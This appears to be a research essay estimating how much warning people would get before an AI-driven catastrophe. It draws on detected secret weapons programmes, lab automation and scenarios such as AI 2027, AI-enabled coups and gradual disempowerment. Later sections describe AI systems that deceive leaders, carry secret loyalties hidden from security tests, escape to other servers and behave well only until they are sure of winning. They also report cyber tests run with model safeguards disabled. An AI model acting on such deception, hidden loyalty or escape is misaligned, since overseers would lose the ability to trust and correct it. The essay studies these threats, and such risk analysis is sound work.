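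CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty, and Montzka said the treaty appeared to have passed a major test. It passed partly because the ozone layer reacts slowly. The producers may have added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the gas held in foam and equipment, which will keep leaking out, but the extra ozone loss should be small if production has stopped. Six years from the first illegal emissions to the end of the problem was fast enough for the ozone layer, but would be far too slow for an epidemic.

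### From thousands of tonnes to hundreds of millions

The CFC-11 case bears directly on RAND's greenhouse-gas scenario, which would take a few hundred million tonnes of gas. Take 300 million tonnes as an example. The excess in CFC-11 was 13,000 tonnes a year, so the scenario would need

300,000,000 ÷ 13,000 ≈ 23,000 times as much.

Even if the releases were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about 82,000 tonnes a day, more than six years' worth of the CFC-11 excess. A network that could detect that excess would be very unlikely to miss these releases, provided it measured the gas in question.

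That condition matters because scientists noticed the CFC-11 problem in a gas they had tracked for decades, with a clear idea of how fast it should decline. They would have no baseline for a gas that nobody had measured. The stations also detect only the gas that escapes into the air. Montzka and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the illegal producers had made 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year, several times the excess emissions, because most of the gas stayed inside foam.

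An alarm from the atmosphere also comes after the release has begun. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the gases in RAND's scenario last for hundreds or thousands of years, so any gas released before the alarm would keep warming the planet. The stations could not close a factory, which took a government with authority over the producers, but RAND's scenario assumes an AI has gained control of the chemical plants.

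Judging by this comparison, such a project is very unlikely to go unnoticed until the end, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone could stop the project. The comparison also applies to only one of RAND's hazards, because a station on a Hawaiian volcano could not detect activity in a laboratory or a data centre.

### The cases side by side

Several of the dates below are approximate, and "detection" means the point at which outsiders understood what the project was.

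| Case | Start | First observable signal | Detection | Source of detection | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1981 | 1979 by Gsponer's account, otherwise press reports before 1991 | Mid-1991 | Defector, inspectors, reconnaissance photographs | War in January 1991, destruction from October |
| Natanz | About 2000 | Digging and purchases, by 2001 | Late 2001 to 2002 | Satellites, purchase information, probably an informant | October 2003, for about two years |
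| Fordow | 2007 or earlier | Construction | By September 2009 | Western intelligence, then Iran's own declaration | January 2016 |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | Unidentified building, by 2006 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside | September 2007 |
| Biopreparat | About 1973 | Anthrax outbreak, 1979 | October 1989 | Defector | 1992, disputed |
| Aum Shinrikyo | About 1990 | Complaints about smells, 1993 | November 1994 | Soil tests, suppliers' records | March 1995, after the attack |
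| CFC-11 | About 2013 | Air measurements, from 2013 | May 2018 | Air-monitoring stations | 2018–2019 |

Detection came about two years or less after the start for the two Iranian plants, four years for Aum, five for CFC-11, six for Al Kibar, ten for Iraq and 16 for Biopreparat. The median is five years. Whether detection came in time depends on how long each project needed. None of the four nuclear sites had produced a bomb by the time someone acted, though in Iraq's case the timing was luck. Biopreparat had its weapons long before anyone understood the programme, and Aum had already killed people.

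Physical size was a poor predictor of early discovery. The two largest programmes, Iraq's and the Soviet Union's, stayed hidden longest. Both states were closed and could keep outsiders away from whole sites and punish anyone who talked. Iran was also authoritarian, but by 2001 several governments were already watching it closely, and commercial satellites let private researchers check what they heard. Iran's plants may have been found sooner more because people were looking harder than because of anything about the buildings.

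Much of the delay came after evidence was available. Analysts looking for centrifuges in Iraq overlooked calutrons, the Soviet explanation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak persuaded some experts, and satellites photographed Al Kibar before anyone could identify it. Thorne's advice after Iraq was not to discount any route. This is hard to follow because analysts can't study every factory equally and have to start with some idea of what they expect to find.

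CFC-11 is the exception because no country was supposed to be making the gas for uses that release it into the air, so any sustained rise in emissions needed explaining. Furat looked like many other factories in the country. The data centres and robot plants in AI scenarios are much more like Furat. An agreement that banned some of them, or required owners to declare them all, would make them more like CFC-11.

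### What people inside gave away

Insiders often supplied the missing explanation, as Pasechnik did for Biopreparat. According to the New York Times, at least three knowledgeable Iraqi officials fled after the 1991 war, and one led inspectors to the exact room where Iraq kept its nuclear documents. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, a general closely involved in the programme, left the country. Iraq then released a great deal of information about its centrifuges and bomb design that it had kept from inspectors.

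But a large workforce doesn't guarantee a timely leak. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's programme employed about 27,000 people, yet the defectors who exposed its hidden plants came forward only after the country had lost a war. Pasechnik left Biopreparat as communist rule was collapsing across eastern Europe. People seem to talk when they can get out or when the government they fear looks weak, and neither depends much on how close the project is to finishing. A project that relied on AI for most of its work would also have fewer people who could talk.

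### The programmes missing from the table

The table includes only projects that were eventually discovered, so the five-year median delay is probably too short. Nobody knows how many projects were never discovered. If there were three such projects out of ten, the median delay would be about eight years, halfway between the fifth- and sixth-shortest delays of six and ten years. If most projects were never discovered, there would be no median delay.

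Some secret programmes are confirmed only because the government that ran them later admits to them. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before its president disclosed them in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a programme since at least 1977, when satellites spotted what looked like a nuclear test site, but they weren't certain about the weapons until the president's announcement.

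Secrecy also hides successes, because an intelligence agency that discovers a project early and quietly stops it has good reason not to disclose it. Including such cases would lower the median. Secrecy may also make the "source of detection" column the least reliable part of the table, since agencies protect their informants and may let satellites, inspectors or exiles take the credit, as Lewis thinks happened with Natanz.

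No one can calculate how far these two gaps offset each other. The first is more worrying, because a warning system is meant to catch the projects that would otherwise stay hidden until they succeed. At the beginning of 1989, anyone compiling this table would have had nothing firm to enter for Iraq's calutron programme, which was then eight years old, or for Biopreparat, which was about 16.

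## How far could AI shorten the physical steps?

Past secret programmes lasted long enough for outsiders to find some of them, partly because people had to do all the designing, testing and correcting. If AI did that work much faster, a future project might give less warning than the historical record suggests. How much less depends on how much of the project's time is spent thinking rather than making things.

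### Faster thinking

The simplest model is

project time = physical time + thinking time ÷ speed-up.

Suppose an ordinary factory takes 24 months to build, with 18 months of planning and 6 of physical work. If AI makes the planning ten times faster, the project takes 6 + 18 ÷ 10 = 7.8 months. If AI makes it a thousand times faster, the project takes just over 6 months. Unless the physical work also gets faster, the project can't take less than 6 months, so AI can make it at most four times faster.

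Even people who expect a very fast AI takeover accept this arithmetic. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a shopping trip that takes two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from 3 hours to 1.2, which makes the whole trip only 2.5 times as fast.

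AI may shorten the time outsiders have to react by less than it shortens the whole project. If all the planning happens before construction, and outsiders first notice the factory when construction starts, they have six months to react with or without AI. But builders often stop to redesign things. If 6 of the 18 months of planning fall during construction, outsiders have 12 months to react today and would have 6.6 months if AI made planning ten times faster.

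### Shrinking the physical part

By reducing the number of trials a project needs, AI could finish it in less time than the physical work alone would otherwise take. Suppose a company is developing a new battery and needs six trials, each with a month in the laboratory and three months of analysis and redesign, for a total of 24 months. If AI makes the analysis and redesign ten times faster, the project takes 6 × (1 + 0.3) = 7.8 months. If better analysis also means the company needs only three trials, the project takes 3 × (1 + 0.3) = 3.9 months, which is less than the six months of laboratory work in the original plan.

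Researchers can measure savings of this kind in *self-driving laboratories*, where machine learning chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews a measure called the acceleration factor, which compares how many experiments two strategies need to reach the same goal. A factor of three means that one strategy needs 20 experiments where the other needs 60. Because the factor counts experiments rather than days, the time saved also depends on how long each experiment takes and how many can run at once.

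Running trials in parallel helps mainly when they don't depend on each other's results. The battery company could test six designs in one month if it had six sets of equipment. But it would have to order the equipment at once, which would give outsiders a shorter but stronger signal.

People put more thought into each test when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast software engineers, who try things constantly because it costs almost nothing, with space probe builders, who plan for years and fit in as many experiments as they can. For an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, a one-day experiment would be like a 27-year wait, so it would have strong reason to plan like the probe builders.

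Their other historical example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take 15 years and which finished two years early, only 13% faster. But most of the mapping happened in the final two years, with better methods and equipment, so anyone extrapolating from the early pace would have badly misjudged the end date. An outsider estimating how long a secret project still needed could make the same mistake.

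Simulation can replace some physical trials entirely, as when AI systems learn to control robots in a virtual world, but it usually replaces only part of the work. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) proposes an AI agent for materials research that accepts a computational prediction when its estimated uncertainty is low and orders a real measurement when it isn't. The time saved depends on how often the agent still needs laboratory measurements.

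Using an existing plant can remove the slowest step, as it did for the first Colossus data centre and Tesla's robot line. But at Tesla, converting a plant shortened construction much more than the time needed to get parts and make the line run properly.

Machines can also work at night and on weekends. A laboratory technician works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so round-the-clock automation could speed up hands-on work about fourfold. It would not make a yeast culture grow faster, because the culture already grows when no one is in the laboratory.

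### What automated laboratories have sped up

In the best-known recent test, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory and asked it to make a standard fluorescent protein more cheaply, using cell machinery in a liquid instead of living cells. According to R&D World, the system ran 36,000 experiments over six months, or about 200 a day, with minimal human intervention.

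*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system designed, ran and interpreted experiments that cut the cost of a protein by 40%, to $422 per gram, and raised the yield 27% above the previous best. The gains in cost and yield are real, but they don't show how much sooner the work finished than it would have with human scientists.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an investor's summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, says the project's system beat the previous best after six rounds. If those rounds filled the project's six months, each took about a month. A language model can design experiments in minutes or hours, so most of each month presumably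 went on laboratory work and preparing the next round.

Kelly says the system won by running experiments 24 hours a day and sharing data across a hundred hypotheses at once, not by being more intelligent. In terms of the model, the thinking was already fast, and the further gains came from doing more physical work in parallel.

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* describes the same shift in research where each experiment is valuable and slow. In that research, the physical experiment now takes up most of the schedule, and the AI's work takes up little.

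AI is also making more of the decisions about what to study. In September 2026 Chalmers, a Swedish university, reported that a robot scientist called Eve, updated with large language models, had found open questions about baker's yeast, recommended experiments and refined its knowledge from the results. The university still calls it unusual to combine AI reasoning with practical experiments in this way.

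Reliability remains a problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment or waste scarce materials, which makes it more serious than a false sentence. Smaller faults also cause delays. The title of Patrick Sisson's Scientific American article about self-driving laboratories, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026), suggests that people still have to step in when something goes wrong. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes testing how these systems cope with slipped grips, misplaced containers and caps that won't turn. It also recommends that anyone who reports a laboratory's speed state how long a batch takes, how many devices run in parallel and what was lost to failures, because comparing unequal workloads can make a laboratory look faster than it is.

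All this evidence comes from small, repeatable experiments in laboratories that already existed. A robot can run thousands of such experiments at once, but starting many power stations at once doesn't finish any of them sooner. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to how much AI could speed up biology or materials science, but a poor guide to how much it could speed up building factories and power lines.

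### The case for very short windows

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence would not need human factories and power lines. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that a powerful enough AI with a reasonable connection to the outside world could become independent of human infrastructure without much difficulty. His usual example is molecular nanotechnology, which means machines built by controlling individual molecules. He calls this a lower bound on what such an AI could do, because something much smarter than people might find a better way. If he is right, an AI could skip the years it would take to build a robot workforce.

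Part of the argument is that a smarter mind needs less evidence. The program AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself. In principle, one yes-or-no answer can rule out half the remaining possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions could identify one possibility among about a million (2²⁰). Human scientists are far less efficient than that. But laboratory results are noisy and seldom divide the possibilities in half, and the right answer has to be among the possibilities being considered.

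*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book, points to algae as proof that microscopic solar-powered factories can exist and double in number in less than a day. Evolution made them by accident, through small changes that each had to be useful on their own. An engineer can change many things at once, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do better than evolution, and much faster. They accept that it would need physical tests but don't think these would hold it back much.

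One suggestion is that AI could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, the 18 months of planning in the factory example would take about 80 minutes. But the factory would still take six months, compared with 7.8 months if AI thought only ten times faster, so the argument for very short windows depends mostly on how much AI could speed up the physical steps.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a good point that people often wait for tests they don't need. By their account, nobody tested Einstein's theory of general relativity on new data for eight years, until a solar eclipse in 1919. Careful thinkers could already have seen that the theory was right, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. They add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested it in less than a day with clocks on satellites. But rockets and satellites took decades to develop, so even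 that fast test relies on other people's slow work.

Algae show how fast a self-copying machine can multiply once it exists, but the time needed to invent a new one depends on how many rounds of experiments the inventor needs and how long each takes. If each round took a week, ten rounds would take ten weeks and 500 would take almost ten years. *Contra EY*, an early reply that questions whether an AI could manage without trial and error, notes that *AGI Ruin* gives no explicit timeline.

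### What happened when people tried

In the early 2000s, a group of scientists called the Nanofactory Collaboration tried to develop a version of this technology that would assemble diamond-like materials a few atoms at a time. It planned to have working nanofactories on sale by 2030. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) reviews this history from the viewpoint of a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale.

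As far as titotal could tell, every publication the collaboration listed was theoretical or computational. The one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images of its surface. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. They switched to silicon, which was much easier to work with. The calculations about diamond had no practical use while nobody could see whether an experiment had worked.

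At the current rate of research, titotal guesses that such nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. Past forecasts have been too optimistic, which is some reason to take this guess seriously. For example, Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

AI would speed up the work, but titotal expects the experiments to determine how fast it goes. People have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why earlier attempts failed. A fully automated laboratory might avoid this, but someone has to build it first. Simulations don't remove the wait either, because accurate ones can take days or weeks even on supercomputers. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* adds that engineers still model many complex systems from experimental data because they can't derive the behaviour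 from basic physics.

Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, replied that this answers the wrong question. He agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't develop the technology soon, but asked whether a million superintelligences could within a few years. He put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory-like technology at about 50%, and the chance of a diamond-like one at about 5%. He admitted that his numbers were guesses, but said titotal's seemed to be guesses too.

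titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed most about the laboratory. titotal thought an AI that relied on human staff would have to work at human speed, and that building an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought the staff would only have to carry out instructions, and that a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants" might build the automated laboratory in less than a year and would need a few years at most. titotal asked whether all of those servants would keep the project secret.

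Kokotajlo said he wasn't assuming secrecy, and that the work would probably be significantly harder in secret. The fastest scenario needs a whole country's help, which outsiders would notice unless the AI had already won their trust. In that case, as in AI 2027, the point of no return might come before the nanotechnology. A small secret project would be harder to detect, but would probably take longer because it would have less labor and equipment.

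Readers on LessWrong, where titotal also posted the review, argued about whether the failure of one proposed mechanism should make anyone less worried. One described a person who predicts that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, learns that the boilers are fine, and then predicts that it will hit a sandbar. The person could still be right but should be somewhat less sure. Others replied that the boilers were only an example. That may be a fair defence of the overall prediction, but it doesn't help estimate how much warning there would be, because that depends on how long a specific mechanism would take.

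Advanced nanotechnology might also look a lot like biotechnology. *Will nanotech/biotech be what leads to AI doom?* argues that living cells are already close to the physical limits for storing information and using energy, so even a superintelligence couldn't design tiny robots that were vastly more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares instead stress the strength of materials, where cells are far from the physical limit. Both could be right. But if the useful machines were modified cells, the time they take to grow would limit how quickly anyone could test them.

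More careful estimates should be possible. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI complains that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, assuming a certain number of AI workers with certain equipment, and estimating how long they would need. The researchers could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour might double in weeks. Until someone does the same for nanotechnology, estimates of the window, whether weeks or decades, rest on guesses about the number of experiments needed.

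### Speed limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for slowness in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because companies still have to turn those methods into products, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Electric generators had been in use for nearly 40 years before they measurably raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

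Narayanan and Kapoor's most useful example for physical work is the self-driving car. Developers improved self-driving cars, like AlphaZero, through a loop of practice and correction. This took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for the cars, because safety limited how much driving each new version could do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever mistakes are costly or knowledge comes from experiments on people, as in drug testing. They also think societies shouldn't let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly.

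The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. If people can learn from so little practice, the two decades reflect how inefficiently past AI learned, and better AI could need much less time. This reply is strong on learning to drive but weaker on proving that a car is safe, because serious crashes are so rare that a company has to drive a great many miles to show that its cars have fewer of them.

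The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while hospitals were still slow to adopt official AI tools. The group concedes that industry has more barriers, especially when companies have to build robots and refit factories, but it thinks these can be overcome.

How much a limit would slow a catastrophe depends on why the limit exists. A drug company tests slowly because the law and its own ethics require it. An AI or a group that didn't care about harming people would ignore those rules, so the length of an ordinary drug trial is a poor guide to how long a hostile project would take. Rules would slow anyone who needs permits, customers and public approval, such as the builders of a large robot workforce, but a government that thought it was in a race could waive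 them.

### Which durations would survive better AI

The table applies this reasoning to some published durations for the steps in these scenarios. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has tested these durations against a superintelligence.

| Published duration | What takes the time | Would it survive much better AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Days for infections to double | Illness passing between people | Yes, for a given disease and the same human behaviour |
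| 7–10 days to turn nuclear metal into bomb parts | Physical work, since the estimate assumes complete preparation | Mostly |
| About two weeks to ship goods across the Pacific | Sailing | Yes for heavy freight, but light goods can fly |
| Six to nine months to build a factory in China | Construction at an already fast pace | Mostly, unless an existing building will do |
| About three and a half years to open TSMC's first Arizona plant | Construction, specialised machines and getting production to work | Partly |
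| Just over one year to 3.6 years to build a large data centre | Construction and waiting for power and equipment | Poorly, since people have already done it in about four months |
| At least a decade to make mirror bacteria | Unsolved scientific problems | Poorly, unless most of the time is laboratory work |
| At least 60 years to make nanofactories | Unsolved scientific problems, if they are solvable | Very poorly |

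The short durations are the most reliable because they include little thinking time for AI to cut. For the longer ones, the fastest case on record is a better guide than the average, because someone in a hurry has already removed much of the waiting. Even a record only shows what people have managed, and an AI with good robots might beat it.

The longest estimates imply the most warning but are the least reliable. They are mostly estimates of how long human scientists would take to solve unsolved problems, and AI has recently been speeding up that kind of work in mathematics. Laboratory sciences have changed less, but a forecast made a few years ago may already be out of date.

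How much AI could shorten the ten years for mirror life depends on how much of that time is unavoidable laboratory work, and we don't have that breakdown. If two years are laboratory work and eight are thinking, making the thinking ten times faster would cut the total to 2.8 years. If eight years are laboratory work and only two are thinking, the project would still take 8.2 years.

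## Which routes to catastrophe have no slow physical step?

Even a superintelligent AI might need months to build a factory, but that delay gives people time only if the catastrophe requires the factory. An attacker could instead use machines and weapons that already exist. A person or an AI could also take control of a government first and build afterwards. Or governments could order the factories themselves, so the slow steps would happen openly and with official approval. People might then know exactly how long the physical work takes and still get no usable warning from it.

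### Machines and weapons that already exist

The world's power grids and nuclear arsenals took decades to build, but anyone who broke into the computers that run them, or deceived the people in charge, would not have to repeat that work. The attack would mostly take thinking time, which AI can shorten.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests how well AI models can break into computer networks. It published results from its hardest test so far on 1 December 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the target was a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

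| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

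The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore don't show that a customer using the public version could break into a real company.

The test results give an idea of how short the detection window could be. Suppose the first trace appears when the attack starts, and defenders can do nothing once the attacker has full control. A median attack by GPT-6.2 Astra that began at six in the evening would be over by about half past nine the next morning. If defenders need 12 hours to notice and six more to decide and respond, they would have 24.6 hours to spare against GPT-6 Astra but would be 2.6 hours too late against GPT-6.2 Astra. A good security team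 might notice much sooner, but the test had no defenders, so it couldn't measure this.

Equipment such as pumps and generators runs on more specialised software. Earlier in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the institute's simulation of an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that no one had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.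 The attackers were exploiting weaknesses that defenders already knew about, so ordinary security work would have stopped many of the attacks. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* says the agency also expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

A long power cut could kill many people, but that falls far short of killing most of humanity or causing a permanent loss of control. None of the five scenarios discussed earlier reaches either outcome by cyberattack alone. In *AI 2027*, hacking matters partly because an AI could use it to escape from its developer and set itself up on other people's servers. Slow physical steps can also work against the defenders. If an attack damages equipment, people lose the services it provided while manufacturers make and ship replacements.

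Nuclear weapons could do far more damage, and the slow work of building them is already done. RAND's study considered three ways an AI might use them and, according to *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, treated two as serious risks: deceiving the people who can order a launch, and gaining unauthorised control of the weapons. RAND did not count either as a route to extinction, because it expected some people to survive the nuclear winter. A launch would still give little warning. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and nobody can call it back.

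The main protection against a launch based on false information is that people have to believe the information first. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Armed forces that gave such posts to AI would lose this check. In *AI 2027*, American commanders are uneasy about taking humans out of the loop but do it anyway, because their AI has told them that China is building terrifying new weapons.

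### Taking control without killing everyone

RAND asked how an AI could kill every human. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that people who seize power rarely need to kill everyone. Instead, they show enough force to make resistance look pointless. An AI could also spread persuasive stories and pay people to work for it.

The reply's historical example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people and led all 9 million inhabitants of the Netherlands to surrender. The share killed was

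1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%.

According to the reply, once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. A commenter on the post who defends the argument adds that the AI would have billions of years.

If that is right, the slow steps in RAND's study lose most of their value as warnings. Making a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gas would still take a huge industry, but an AI that already ruled the world could build that industry openly over a century, because the people who saw it couldn't stop it.

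One reader accused the Observatory of unfairly changing the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. This is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the study to estimate warning time, because warning has to come before people lose control.

The Dutch example is weaker than it looks. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion in which more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died. Including them raises the share of the population killed to nearly 0.04%, which is still tiny. But the number of deaths doesn't explain the surrender. German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, roughly 0.09% of the population and seven times the Rotterdam figure, and Britain fought on. The Dutch faced a German army in their country that they could not defeat and a threat to bomb Utrecht next, while the Channel kept the German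 army out of Britain.

Germany had taken years to build that army and had been rearming openly since 1935. The surrender was very quick, but it followed a slow build-up that other governments watched and failed to stop. The example supports the claim that rulers can take control while killing few people, though it doesn't show that they can do so without slow physical preparation. An AI would need a substitute for the army, such as existing weapons, the loyalty of a country's own forces, or enough influence over the country's leaders to avoid fighting altogether.

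The occupation also ended after five years. The Dutch government had escaped to London, and Allied armies drove the Germans out. An AI that controlled one country would face the same danger from other countries. It would have unlimited time only if it controlled, or could hold off, everyone who could remove it.

### Coups that need fewer people

A group of people could also use AI to take control, a danger that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a country by force normally needs many supporters, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. In August 1991, for example, senior Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

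Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle and let a very small group, or even one person, carry out a coup in an established democracy. They describe three ways this might happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. People who run an AI project could build in secret loyalties, so that a system passes its security tests and later serves its makers. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, weapons development and cyberattacks.

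Some of this would take visible physical work, such as building an army of robots, but a government could say the robots were for national defence. Replacing officials and analysts needs only software on computers the government already has, and from outside it would look like an efficiency programme.

An AI system's secret loyalty might leave no outward trace until the system acted on it. The evidence would be in the model and its developers' training records, where a neighbour or satellite analyst could not find it.

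### Factories that governments want

The factory zones in *AI 2027* are visible and popular. The American and Chinese governments waive the usual regulations there and let AI act as central planner. People who have lost their jobs to AI move in for very high pay and take building instructions from the AI through phones and augmented-reality glasses. According to the short summary of *AI 2027*, the AI has little trouble arranging this because it is "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

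In the formula, the time to notice is already close to zero, so adding satellites or inspectors would make no difference. The time to decide has no limit, because nobody with the power to stop the factories thinks there is a decision to make.

People in the story do object. In late 2027 China's leader, frightened by evidence that the AIs may be misaligned, offers major concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. The President believes the United States is winning and carries on. A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial, and the public remembers earlier warnings of AI disasters that never happened. By mid-2028 safety researchers are widely mocked. People trust the AI more each week that it doesn't betray them, but it is waiting only because its chances of success improve with time.

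An AI that behaves well until it is sure of winning would be hard for any warning system to detect, because a safe AI would also behave well. A year of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of safety, but a government can't treat every success as a threat. In August 2027 officials had agreed to set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but such a system helps only if someone in authority is suspicious enough to use it.

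The story assumes that two rival governments would both approve the build-up. A real build-up would need to satisfy many more people, including courts, local officials and voters, some of whom might delay it for reasons unrelated to an AI takeover. Those delays could be useful, but they would be political, and a government in a hurry can remove them, as both governments do in the story when they create the zones.

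### Losing control without a takeover

In *AI 2027*, people approve the factories because an AI deceives them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no AI deceived anyone or tried to seize power.

Their argument starts from why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. People vote, strike and choose what to buy. Less obviously, companies and states need them. In the United States, pay for work makes up around 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictatorship needs human police, who might refuse an order.

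If AI did most of this work more cheaply, companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. States funded by oil tend to depend less on their citizens and be less accountable to them, and the same might be true of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Each change would make the next one harder to resist. For example, AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could make them richer.

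In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose most of their influence. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

People would have plenty of time to notice this process, since it might take decades and leave traces in public statistics. But no particular figure marks the point where it becomes irreversible. Suppose labour's share of income, which has been stable for over a century, began to fall by three percentage points a year from 60%. If people lost the power to reverse the trend when the share reached 30%, they would have ten years. If they lost it at 50%, they would have just over three. The statistics would look the same in both cases, and economic growth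 might be excellent in the meantime.

It is much less certain that gradual disempowerment would run to the end. *AI 2027* at least names the month in which control is lost, so readers can argue about the steps before it. Gradual disempowerment involves many companies and governments, and people could change course at many points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment and political conflict might well interrupt that progress, though this would not necessarily prevent a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a version in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a single critical event causes a catastrophe. The final event could be quick even if the weakening had taken years.

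### What people can still refuse to do

The best reply to these objections is that even after winning over a government, an AI would need human workers until robots could replace them, and those workers could refuse to cooperate.

The Netherlands offers another test of this. In September 1944 the Dutch government in London called a railway strike, and about 30,000 workers stayed away until the liberation. But the Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed. In retaliation for the strike, they also banned food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks, which contributed to a famine that killed around 20,000 people.

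The slow work of building robots would still matter after a political takeover, because an AI would need them to replace human workers. If a ruler or an AI needed three more years to replace its workers, people would have up to three years in which refusing to work could succeed, so the point of no return would come later than it had seemed.

People would have to know that something was wrong, agree on what to do and act together before the replacements were ready. In *AI 2027* most people are content. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might let a state predict unrest and stop it before it grew. People who seized power with existing weapons or the backing of loyal human forces could also hold it for a long time without robots, as many dictators have. So the construction time does offer a second chance, but it would be unwise to count all of it as warning.

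It also won't help against a nuclear launch, where people have to refuse within minutes.

An AI that tried to take control by itself would need skills that outsiders can test for. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The December cyber test, which came after the report, shows rapid progress in at least one of these skills, gaining access. A human-led coup or a gradual loss of influence would require fewer of these skills, because people would give the AI its access and orders.

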